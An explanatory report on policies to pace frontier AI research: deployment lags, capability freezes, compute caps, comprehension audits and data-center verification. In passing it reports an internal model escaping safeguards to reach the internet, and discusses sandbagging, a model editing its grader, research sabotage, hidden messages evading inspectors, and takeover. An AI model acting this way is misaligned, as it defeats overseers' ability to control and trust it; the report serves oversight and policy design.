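The only lag in force is also the shortest. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which describes the wait as an experiment. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

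Amodei proposes the 60-to-90-day period for legislation, with exceptions for safety and security work. Anthropic hasn't adopted it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits against full recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for a law.

The nine-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues offered it in *How to pace the US frontier* as their best guess for a rule the US government could impose. They credit the idea to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

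Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the shorter lags into the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day lag delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day lag by 37 days. As in the table, the delays are short because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up, and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would delay superintelligence by less than that.

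Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop rather than slow down, finds the 14-day wait almost laughably inadequate. For the sake of argument, Häggström assumes that the critical stretch of self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude. Even if Anthropic stopped all research during every wait, the six waits would total 84 days.

Anthropic also decided that month to postpone pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This could have a bigger effect in the short run. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more, nearly twice the 23 days that the 14-day lag adds by the sixth model in the table. But experiments can continue in the meantime, and Anthropic may recover some of the lost time by training with better algorithms in January.

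Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become. Such limits would go further than the capability freeze described here, which lets a developer build a stronger model but not use it for research.

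### Setting the level for a freeze

Enforcing a freeze requires a measure of capability, while a lag can be enforced using dates alone. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps adjusted to give more weight to risky abilities such as automating AI research. They would include some private benchmarks so that developers couldn't train models specifically to score well.

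The index may be too coarse to serve as a legal boundary. Successive models can score only a point apart, so a small measurement error could decide whether a developer may use its new model. A general index could also miss a model that is excellent at research but mediocre at everything else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated research. One of them said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

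Developers would have a strong incentive to make their models underperform on the test, a practice known as sandbagging. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect it by training a copy of the model on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. AI systems could also check the company's research for signs that the developer trained the model to sandbag. Both checks require deep access to the company.

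A freeze also doesn't stop a developer from running more copies of an approved model or improving the software around it. An auditor who tested only the model itself would miss gains from better software.

A fixed level is a problem if only one country adopts it, because rivals will eventually pass it. Lifland and colleagues think a fixed level would be feasible for the US alone only if it were fairly high. A lag avoids this problem because its ceiling rises as newer models become old enough to qualify.

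### Lags compared with compute caps

In August, Lifland and colleagues compared a nine-month lag with rules that reserve most of a developer's compute for customers and safety research. In their projections, the lag allowed faster progress than the rules did at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. This is an advantage if, as they believe, the greatest danger comes late, when research is fastest. The lag could also appeal to people who doubt that AI will speed up research much, since they would expect it to slow progress only slightly.

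They also value the lag because it gives people time to check a new model for harmful behavior before it does AI research. A model that does this research could sabotage it, or train the next model to share its own goals.

By November, two members of the group leaned slightly the other way. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge that a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research is about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has more long-term benefits. Lifland and Dean would ideally combine the two, but would support whichever turned out to be much more feasible, and they say they may well change their minds.

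They were responding to Hubinger, who prefers blocking the internal use of new models to reallocating compute. Hubinger mostly has in mind requiring developers to assess a model's risks before using it, so the length of the wait would depend on the findings. This has an advantage over a fixed lag, which keeps a harmless model out of research for as long as a dangerous one and then lets both in. But it makes the delay depend on the assessor's judgment, which a company can try to influence.

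The estimated delays favor the cap, though they come from separate analyses. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, about three times as long as Gould and Bostock's figure for a 60-day lag. But the cap is severe. The hypothetical developer uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research and would have to give up more than three quarters of that research compute. Tadepalli found that AI itself caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, which also favors a cap because a lag doesn't limit growth in research compute.

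A long lag can also let a developer build up better models that it can't yet use for research. If the government ended the nine-month lag in the table just after the developer finished its fifth model, the developer could immediately switch its research from its second model to its fifth, making research about 3.4 times as fast. Ending the compute cap would only double the pace.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a related objection, that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on how well the models were aligned. This objection is most serious if nobody may use the new model. If the lag covers only a developer's own research, customers can use the model first and may reveal problems. Lifland and colleagues see that as good for society, because the public would no longer be the last to find out what the newest models can do. But some of those customers may be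 other AI developers, and the developer's own researchers could use the model for research through private accounts. A lag that also covers outside use would prevent such research use, but the developer would have to either keep the model from customers or check what they do with it.

### What an auditor would have to see

To enforce a lag, an auditor has to know when the developer finished each model, which is hard to determine because developers can keep training a model after they start using it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the lag when the developer files a hash of the model's weights with an auditor. The developer could use that version only for safety testing for the first 10 days, a period that might rise to 90 days in later years.

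Under this proposal, a developer could keep training a model during its waiting period, because blocking further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would let better algorithms accumulate. The rule would cover a model family once any version became substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

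The hash prevents a developer from swapping in a different model, but it may be too strict. Changing a single parameter produces a new hash, so even a small fix would restart the waiting period. A rule that accepted "similar" versions would avoid this, but a developer could then file an early, weak version and replace it with a much better one when the wait ended.

The auditor also has to know what the new model is doing. With Larsen and Dean's compute log, an auditor could search for a model still in its waiting period and follow the links to any research jobs it had started. If the rule had exceptions for safety work, the auditor would also have to decide which jobs qualified. Lifland and colleagues would drop the exceptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to exploit.

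| Rule | What the auditor must know |
|---|---|
| Deployment lag | When the developer finished each model, and what it uses the newest ones for |
| Capability freeze | How capable each model really is, and what the strongest ones are doing |
| Compute cap | How much compute the developer has, and how much goes to capabilities research |

Lifland argues that an auditor enforcing a lag would still have to count compute, because a developer can do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. So a lag needs nearly the same compute records as a cap, plus a record of which model did what. But an auditor enforcing a short ban on all internal use except testing could avoid the hardest part of enforcing a cap, which is deciding how much of the company's work counts as capabilities research.

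### Keeping people in the loop on purpose

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what makes approval meaningful. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does much of the work.

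Human approval can easily become a formality. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the output. A person can approve output without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues analyzed, the amount of code rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

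Their remedy, proposed in October 2026, is a comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to the training recipe, and asks the people responsible to explain it in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. The audit is much like a thesis defense, except that an AI system may have done most of the writing.

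At least one person on the team must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its main decisions. The standard for experimental results is a bit lower. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. So a team could pass while knowing very little about what its model has learned.

If a team fails, the company must stop using or releasing anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole department could lose its permission to release systems and have to withdraw earlier ones. Individuals wouldn't be punished, and the company could appeal.

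**How many audits are enough.** If a share p of projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. If only 5% would fail, reaching 99% takes 90 audits, and 17 audits would find no failures 42% of the time. Random audits can detect a company-wide loss of understanding, but they would probably miss a single sabotaged experiment. Auditors could also choose projects that show signs of poor human review.

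The simplest way for a company to game these audits is to have the team cram. Auditors would therefore prepare without telling the team, give it little notice, and look for records showing that people understood the work when they approved it. They would also depart from their planned questions to catch rehearsed answers. But an AI system could write convincing design notes during the project, and the records would then not show whether people had understood the work. A team could also have one member study everything while the rest approved the agents' work without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues would allow this in principle, because the audit tests what the team knows collectively. It may not be a bad outcome if that person has the authority to stop the work.

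The meetings would take little staff time. Seventeen ninety-minute meetings a quarter, with six contributors each, would use 153 hours, or less than five minutes for each of the hypothetical developer's 2,000 researchers. Auditors would be a larger expense because they need to be experts and spend months learning how the company works.

The largest drawback would be the time that researchers spend understanding work they could otherwise approve unread. Suppose it takes two days to understand a project well enough to pass, and researchers spend half their time on this. Together they could take responsibility for 2,500 projects a week, however many agents the company ran. Doubling the number of researchers would raise that limit. The rule would deliberately make human labor scarce, so headcount would become a useful meter again.

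That limit could still loosen. Agents could write clearer explanations, cutting the time people need from two days to one, or a team could put more work into each project. Bodkin and colleagues define a project by its purpose rather than its size, and one project may include hundreds of agent runs. If projects grew tenfold while the questions stayed at the same level of detail, the same 2,000 people could approve ten times as much research.

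There is also some evidence that taking the time to understand the work slows people down less than it seems. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding without making them significantly faster on average. But experienced researchers directing hundreds of agents probably gain much more speed than developers learning something new, so a rule that made them stop and study the results would slow them down more.

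## The share of computing power spent on capabilities research

A developer with a million chips will make little progress if nearly all of them are used to serve customers. A regulator could therefore meter progress by limiting the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, without limiting the number of chips. A developer that reached the limit would keep its chips, its staff and its newest models, and it could sell the compute it was no longer allowed to use for research.

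Chip counts and power meters can't measure this share, so someone has to record what the chips are doing. Larsen and Dean propose a procedure for this, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures, and its first step is a compute log. Lifland argues that nearly every other limit short of switching the chips off, including deployment lags, would need the same records.

### From a log of jobs to a published split

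Every entry in the log would show who ran the job, on what kind of chip and for how long. The other details depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | What else the company records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Customers' requests | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
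| The company's own use of its models | The same, plus any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Model, tokens, transcript, and the jobs being monitored |

The company would leave out transcripts it has promised not to keep. The links between jobs matter because agents start so much of the work. An auditor who notices an experiment on 500 chips can use the links to find the agent that launched it and any experiments that followed.

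The company then converts its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. The conversion affects the shares as well as the total. For example, a developer that served customers on H20s could make that work look eight times as large by converting by memory bandwidth instead of 8-bit operations. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the logged computing jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The developer also estimates its idle compute, which covers spare chips on standby, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. An auditor needs this estimate because the developer could otherwise leave research jobs out of the log and say the chips were idle.

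Finally, the company would publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. The report would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move them to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reports. They expect liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers themselves.

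The reporting period affects how strict a cap is. If a regulator capped the yearly average at 20%, a developer could use all its chips for capabilities research for 73 days, which might be long enough to train a new model, and then stop for the rest of the year. Capping the average over each two-week period would prevent this.

### The split before and after pacing

Larsen and Dean give an example of a disclosure without pacing and another in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities research. Applied to the hypothetical developer with a million H100-equivalents, they give:

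| Use | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 640,000 (64%) | 190,000 (19%) |
| Customers' requests that feed into training | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Other customers' requests | 190,000 (19%) | 510,000 (51%) |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 40,000 (4%) | 110,000 (11%) |
| Other research and development | 40,000 (4%) | 110,000 (11%) |
| Idle | 70,000 (7%) | 70,000 (7%) |

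The first two rows add up to the developer's capabilities compute, which falls from 660,000 H100-equivalents to 200,000, or from 15.84 million H100-hours a day to 4.8 million. Under the production function given earlier, the pace of research falls to 30% of its old level if AI does all the research. If people still supply all the labor, and labor and experiments have equal weight, the pace falls to 51% of its old level with an elasticity of 0.71 and to 60% with an elasticity of 2.

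Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by one year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to establish a more durable policy. They say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

The same cap would delay a slower intelligence explosion by longer, because it multiplies the time research takes. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold reduction, so fully automated research would take 4.4 times as long. The cap would then cause a year's delay if the research would otherwise take about three and a half months. If people still supplied the labor and the elasticity were 1, the research would take only 2.1 times as long, and the cap would cause a year's delay if the research would otherwise take about eleven months.

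The AI Futures Project's August projections for a related proposal used assumptions that are easier to examine. Lifland and colleagues assumed that the limits begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Group members' median forecasts for that fall between 2027 and 2030. Companies would then use 5% of their compute for capabilities research. Safety research was assumed to improve capabilities by accident, by the same amount as using another 5% of compute for capabilities research, so the effective share is 10%. The rest of the model used the median parameters of two of the group's forecasters.

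### Minimum shares for other uses

The August proposal set minimums for permitted uses instead of a cap on research. A developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The government could also temporarily raise the customer minimum to 100% as a simple way to pause all improvement in frontier models.

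For the hypothetical developer, the two minimums are 700,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents. With another 70,000 idle, it would be 20,000 short of meeting both even if it did no capabilities research. A regulator would have to exclude idle chips from the total or lower the minimums.

Because of the requirement to publish, auditors don't have to decide which projects are really about safety. They only need to check that the developer published the code and results. A developer that labeled capabilities research as safety research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues would allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors for more. But the developer would still have to publish any progress on capabilities.

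Strict publication rules could make the safety research less useful, because researchers would avoid working with the company's best production code. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, small enough to tolerate even if developers effectively spent all of it on capabilities. They would adjust the exceptions until the research produced enough safety progress without too much capabilities progress, then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%.

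Another weakness of a constant share, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, is that most of the time it gains comes while AI systems are still too weak to help much with safety research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof makes a similar objection to pauses and favors research compute limits that change over time, along with a tax on deploying models above a certain capability.

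In August, Lifland and colleagues thought the ideal would be to use safety cases to limit each company's assessed risk. A safety case is a company's argument that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Blocking dangerous deployments might also slow companies too late. A cap on research compute avoids arguments about how dangerous a particular model is, though it leads to arguments about what counts as research.

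### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which covers the company's October 2026 stock-market filing. Most of that went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. This estimate is consistent with the 21% for customers in Larsen and Dean's unpaced example, but it would also be consistent with 30%.

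The filing gives shares of spending, which can differ a lot from shares of chip-hours. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that Anthropic had $5 billion of short-term compute expenses in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. That was about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter. If the short-term chips cost twice as much per hour, half of the money bought only a third of the chip-hours. If Anthropic used those chips mainly for customers, the customers' share of spending would be larger than their share of chip-hours.

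Accounting changes can also affect the split. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It now leases more of its equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and accounting rules treat these leases more like investments. The costs can therefore appear at different times even if the chips do the same work.

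Anthropic doesn't disclose how many tokens it processes for customers, how much of its contracted capacity has arrived, or how much is in use, so outsiders can't calculate the idle share. The 2026 results are also unaudited, and the accounting category "research and development" includes safety research as well as capabilities research.

Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require disclosure of token volumes and of revenue and cost per token, using a common definition of a token. They compare this to the rules for oil and gas producers, which must report how much they produce, the average price and the average cost. Their concern is with investors, but a regulator could also use token volumes, along with a rough figure for how many tokens a chip can produce, to estimate the compute used to serve customers. The remaining compute would be an upper limit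 on the amount used for research.

Anthropic has published a more detailed breakdown of its research compute, but only for the week of July 13–20. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research used about 12%. In Larsen and Dean's unpaced example, work that doesn't advance capabilities also makes up about 6% of research and development, or 4 percentage points out of 68.

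These are Anthropic's own estimates, and METR never completed the check that might have tested them. One week is also a short sample, because chip allocation can change quickly. OpenAI's restriction on its Astra model moved more than half of that model's chips in about a week. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on pacing.

For other developers, outsiders mostly have estimates of total compute, such as Epoch AI's figures for the five leading developers. An auditor could compare such an estimate with a company's log to check whether the log omits a large amount of compute.

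### Defining capabilities research

Larsen and Dean define capabilities research as any work that makes AI more capable, including data filtering and any internal inference that supports such work. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a developer can't greatly improve its models through work outside it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially. The restriction must still do so when companies change or relabel their work to avoid it. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it.

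Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield reject this because they want companies to use their remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but would consider dropping these exceptions if they proved too hard to judge. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They treat activities that use very little compute as negligible.

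IFP would regulate less. It would encourage companies to move resources away from only the riskiest automated research, and only after they cross a threshold. This would leave ordinary research alone, but someone would have to know in advance which research is dangerous.

Some safety work is hard to classify under any of these definitions. Suppose a model has been cheating on practice tasks by editing the program that grades it, and a team trains it to stop. This makes the model more trustworthy, but it also makes training more effective, because the model now has to learn the task to earn its reward. Larsen and Dean's definition would count this work as capabilities research, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting suggests the same classification. A developer at its cap would then have to give up an ordinary experiment to do the work, so the cap could discourage useful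 safety research. Under the August proposal, the developer could count the work toward its safety minimum if it published the results.

Product work can also be borderline. Suppose the hypothetical developer uses 200 chips for a week to adapt a model to fill in a hospital's billing forms. This takes 0.02% of the developer's compute and probably does nothing for AI research, both good reasons not to count it. But a thousand such projects would use 200,000 chips, as much as the whole capabilities allowance in the paced split. If they taught the model general office skills, the next model might be noticeably better. The exception for small amounts of compute would therefore have to apply to the total compute used for each kind of work, rather than to each project.

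The classification of customers' conversations can change later, because a developer might answer a request in January and decide in June to train on the answer. If it did this with a tenth of all its answers to customers under the paced split, where customers use 52% of compute, January's capabilities share would be revised from 20% to 24.2%. The developer would have broken a 20% cap months before anyone could know. A regulator could instead count the compute in the month of the training. That would be easier to enforce, but the developer could build up a large store of conversations first. Moving compute to customers would add to that store, with the customers paying for it.

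### Mislabeled work and compute held elsewhere

Lifland divides the auditor's task into two parts: verifying the developer's claimed split of the compute the auditor can see, and making sure there isn't any other compute. A developer might evade the first check by recording capabilities experiments as safety research or product development. It could evade the second by using compute held elsewhere, for example by having a contractor do the research or renting chips through another company. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so there is plenty to rent.

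The random sample of 30 projects would help detect mislabeling. In the paced split, the developer uses 110,000 H100-equivalents for other research and development. If a tenth of that were really capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. Readers would still have to recognize it from the developer's short description. The sample also wouldn't include compute that the developer never logged.

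Larsen and Dean consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Technical checks on the chips themselves might reduce the need to trust a company's log. But the 6% is a projection for a system that companies have yet to build, and a company's leaders might lie or not know about a conspiracy among their staff.

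If the 6% refers to total compute, the hypothetical developer could use up to 60,000 more H100-equivalents for capabilities research than it reports. A declared share of 20% could actually be 26%, and fully automated research would run at 39% of its unpaced speed instead of 30%. The cap would still slow research a great deal, but an error that large would more than double the 5% share allowed under the August proposal, so stricter caps need more accurate audits. If the 6% refers only to the declared capabilities compute, the error is 12,000 H100-equivalents and matters much less.

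### A fixed share of a growing total

A cap on the share still lets research grow as the developer buys more chips. Anthropic's spending on compute grows an estimated fourfold each year (You). If the hypothetical developer's compute grew that fast, its capabilities research would be back to 660,000 H100-equivalents after about ten months under a 20% cap, or about thirteen months under a 15% cap. Spending is only a rough guide to growth in compute, which would be faster than growth in spending if chips got cheaper and slower if the developer used expensive short-term rentals.

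The developer would still be ten or thirteen months behind where it would have been without the cap. Thirteen months is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year for a 15% cap, but the match may be partly luck, since an intelligence explosion would also depend on software progress.

To keep capabilities compute constant while total compute grew fourfold a year, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 20% to 5% after one year and to 1.25% after two. If audits could miss 6% of total compute, caps that low would be almost impossible to verify. The regulator could instead cap capabilities compute at a fixed amount, such as 4.8 million H100-equivalent hours a day. Setting the same fixed amount for every developer would let smaller companies catch up with the leader, while setting the same percentage would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Under either kind of cap, better algorithms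 would let developers do more with the same compute.

A percentage cap would also give developers an incentive to inflate their total computing power. If the hypothetical developer added old chips worth 250,000 H100-equivalents and gave them undemanding work for customers, a 20% cap would let it use another 50,000 H100-equivalents for research, including its newest chips. A developer owned by a large cloud company might not have to buy any chips. If its parent had another 3 million H100-equivalents serving cloud customers and the regulator counted them all, the 20% cap would allow 800,000 for capabilities research, more than the developer uses now.

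## Checking what a data center is computing

Before relying on a developer's compute log, an inspector has to determine whether the declared chips do the work the developer says they do and whether the developer also has undeclared chips. Lifland raises both questions.

Chip registries, power records and satellite images help inspectors look for undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a practice from nuclear inspections, comparing a building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms. For declared chips, the evidence of what they are computing consists of model weights, code and customers' conversations, which the developer can't let outsiders copy. The main methods are therefore designed to convince an inspector while revealing as little as possible, ideally only whether the developer broke a rule.

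### The chance of catching a violation

Repeating all of a developer's work would take a second set of chips as large as the first, so inspectors would check a random sample. IFP compares this to tax audits, which deter cheating even though nobody audits every receipt. As with comprehension audits, if a share p of the work breaks the rules, n independent checks have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of finding a violation.

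| Share of work that breaks the rules | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the data center. The hypothetical developer with a million H100-equivalents does 24 million chip-hours of work a day. If each check re-runs one chip-hour, 459 checks a day use about 0.002% of that and have a 99% chance of catching a developer that misuses 240,000 chip-hours. The chance of catching a single forbidden experiment of 1,000 chip-hours is only 2%. If the developer ran one such experiment every day, the chance of catching at least one would reach 85% after 100 days.

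The calculation assumes that a check always detects a violation. If checks detect only half of violations, the inspector needs 919 checks instead of 459. The calculation also assumes that the sample comes from everything the chips did, including any jobs missing from the log. An inspector should therefore pick a chip and a time at random, ask what that chip was doing then, and compare the answer with independent evidence.

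The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the penalty. Cankaya borrows a rule for this from cryptography in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under this rule, cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is twenty times the expected gain, a detection probability of just over 5% is enough.

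Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If one honest check in a thousand fails because of a hardware or software error, 459 checks a day produce at least one false alarm on 37% of days. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the draft's version on the forum LessWrong, points out that a cheater could hide among such alarms and let inspectors get used to ignoring them. Repeating failed checks would eliminate false alarms caused by random faults, but not those caused by errors built into the software. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a failure, with the developer disclosing more at each stage until the cause is clear, but hasn't worked out the procedure.

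### Re-running a sample of the work

Before anyone can check a training run by repeating part of it, the developer has to commit to a record that it can't change later. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer divides the run into short segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each one, along with a list of the data used. After each pass through the training data, the developer publishes a single hash that covers all the segments so far in that pass. A random draw chooses which segments to check only after the hash is published. A verifier loads the starting state of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the recorded end state. The developer can delete the records of segments that weren't drawn, which keeps storage manageable.

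The comparison is difficult because chips round the results of their additions, so the order of the additions affects the answer, and that order can change with the number of requests a chip handles at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same model gave 80 different answers to a question it was asked 1,000 times. In the paper's own method, the developer and the inspector use the same random seed, and more than 98% of the tokens then match. With 300 tokens, an inspector using the method could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly switched to a cheaper version of the model, compressed to 4 bits. The inspector can also process the finished text in one pass, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generating it again token by token.

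If the inspector tolerates small mismatches, a developer may be able to hide messages or extra work in them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this tolerance is mostly unnecessary for inference. Apart from a few routines for compressed models, common inference software gave identical results every time under the same conditions. The developer has to record the type of chip, the software versions, the model weights, how it split the model across chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number each time the model runs.

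With this information, a program on an ordinary processor predicted the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip. This makes the check pass or fail, and the inspector doesn't need the same hardware as the developer. Earlier work had forced identical results by changing how the chips do the arithmetic, which reduced throughput by about 20%. The program is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not yet made it fast.

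Checks on training are much less ready. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so a mismatch between their hashes proves nothing. *OVIG* (2026) also describes exact replay as hard to deploy in optimized training systems, and instead accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. *SciCheck* measures the difference between the re-run and the recorded result, relative to how much the model changed during the segment. One LessWrong reader objects that exact replay would require every library, custom routine and data pipeline to always behave identically, and that developers would respond by moving serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. This leaves a large gap in any effort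 to pace research, because experiments involve a lot of training.

The inspector also needs somewhere to re-run the computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a data center that both sides trust, but notes that the center would need access to the developer's code, which governments might one day guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) limits the exposure by re-running only a chosen part of the model, for chosen steps, inside secure hardware.

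Cankaya's draft proposes putting at least three small clusters inside the developer's building, with no connection to any outside network. The developer's side, the inspector's side and a third party would each supply one. All three would receive the same data, and nothing could leave unless their outputs matched. This might take as few as three racks.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace such clusters. They let a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 2,000-token answer would take 61 days. IFP notes that an earlier series of prizes made other zero-knowledge proofs 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on average, and up to 150 times faster in one category. With a 150-fold speedup, the answer would still take almost ten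 hours.

### Signed records from the chip

Some chips can produce evidence about themselves, a feature called attestation. When a program starts in a protected part of the chip, the hardware computes a hash of the code and signs it with a built-in key. An inspector can then check the signature and compare the hash with a list of approved programs without seeing the code or the data. Nvidia already sells an early version called Confidential Computing, and IFP thinks chipmakers could improve it a great deal.

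A signature shows which program ran, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the inspector also has to know what the program does. Software could have the same hash whether it is answering customers' questions or a research agent's. Valid signatures can also accompany a bad result. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* describes an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a sabotaged model whose signatures are all valid. *OVIG* calls hardware attestation "important but incomplete" because even protected programs can be exposed to attacks through the chip's inner workings or the machine around it.

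Rival states would also each have to trust the other's chips or those of a commercial supplier, and Cankaya thinks they probably won't. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Designing new AI chips for the purpose would also take years.

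Signed records could still make other evidence more useful. For example, secure hardware could stop a developer from passing off old readings of a chip's power use and temperature as new. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested a classifier that uses such readings. It was 98.2% accurate on ordinary and disguised work combined. On kinds of disguise new to it, its accuracy averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% when the tests included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier.

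The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training jobs as training. At that rate, a data center running 10,000 such jobs a day would produce about 306 false alarms daily, so these readings are better for choosing what to inspect than for proving a violation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores inferring how busy a chip is from delays in its calculations and memory, as a fallback for untrusted chips.

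### Measuring network traffic

A network tap copies the messages that pass through a cable. On an optical cable, it can do this with a splitter that diverts part of the light and leaves the rest to continue as before. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes how an inspector could use one without reading anybody's data:

1. The developer declares what its chips are doing.
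2. The tap records the time of each message, hashes its contents and signs the result. The inspector receives the hashes and basic delivery information, and the developer keeps the contents.
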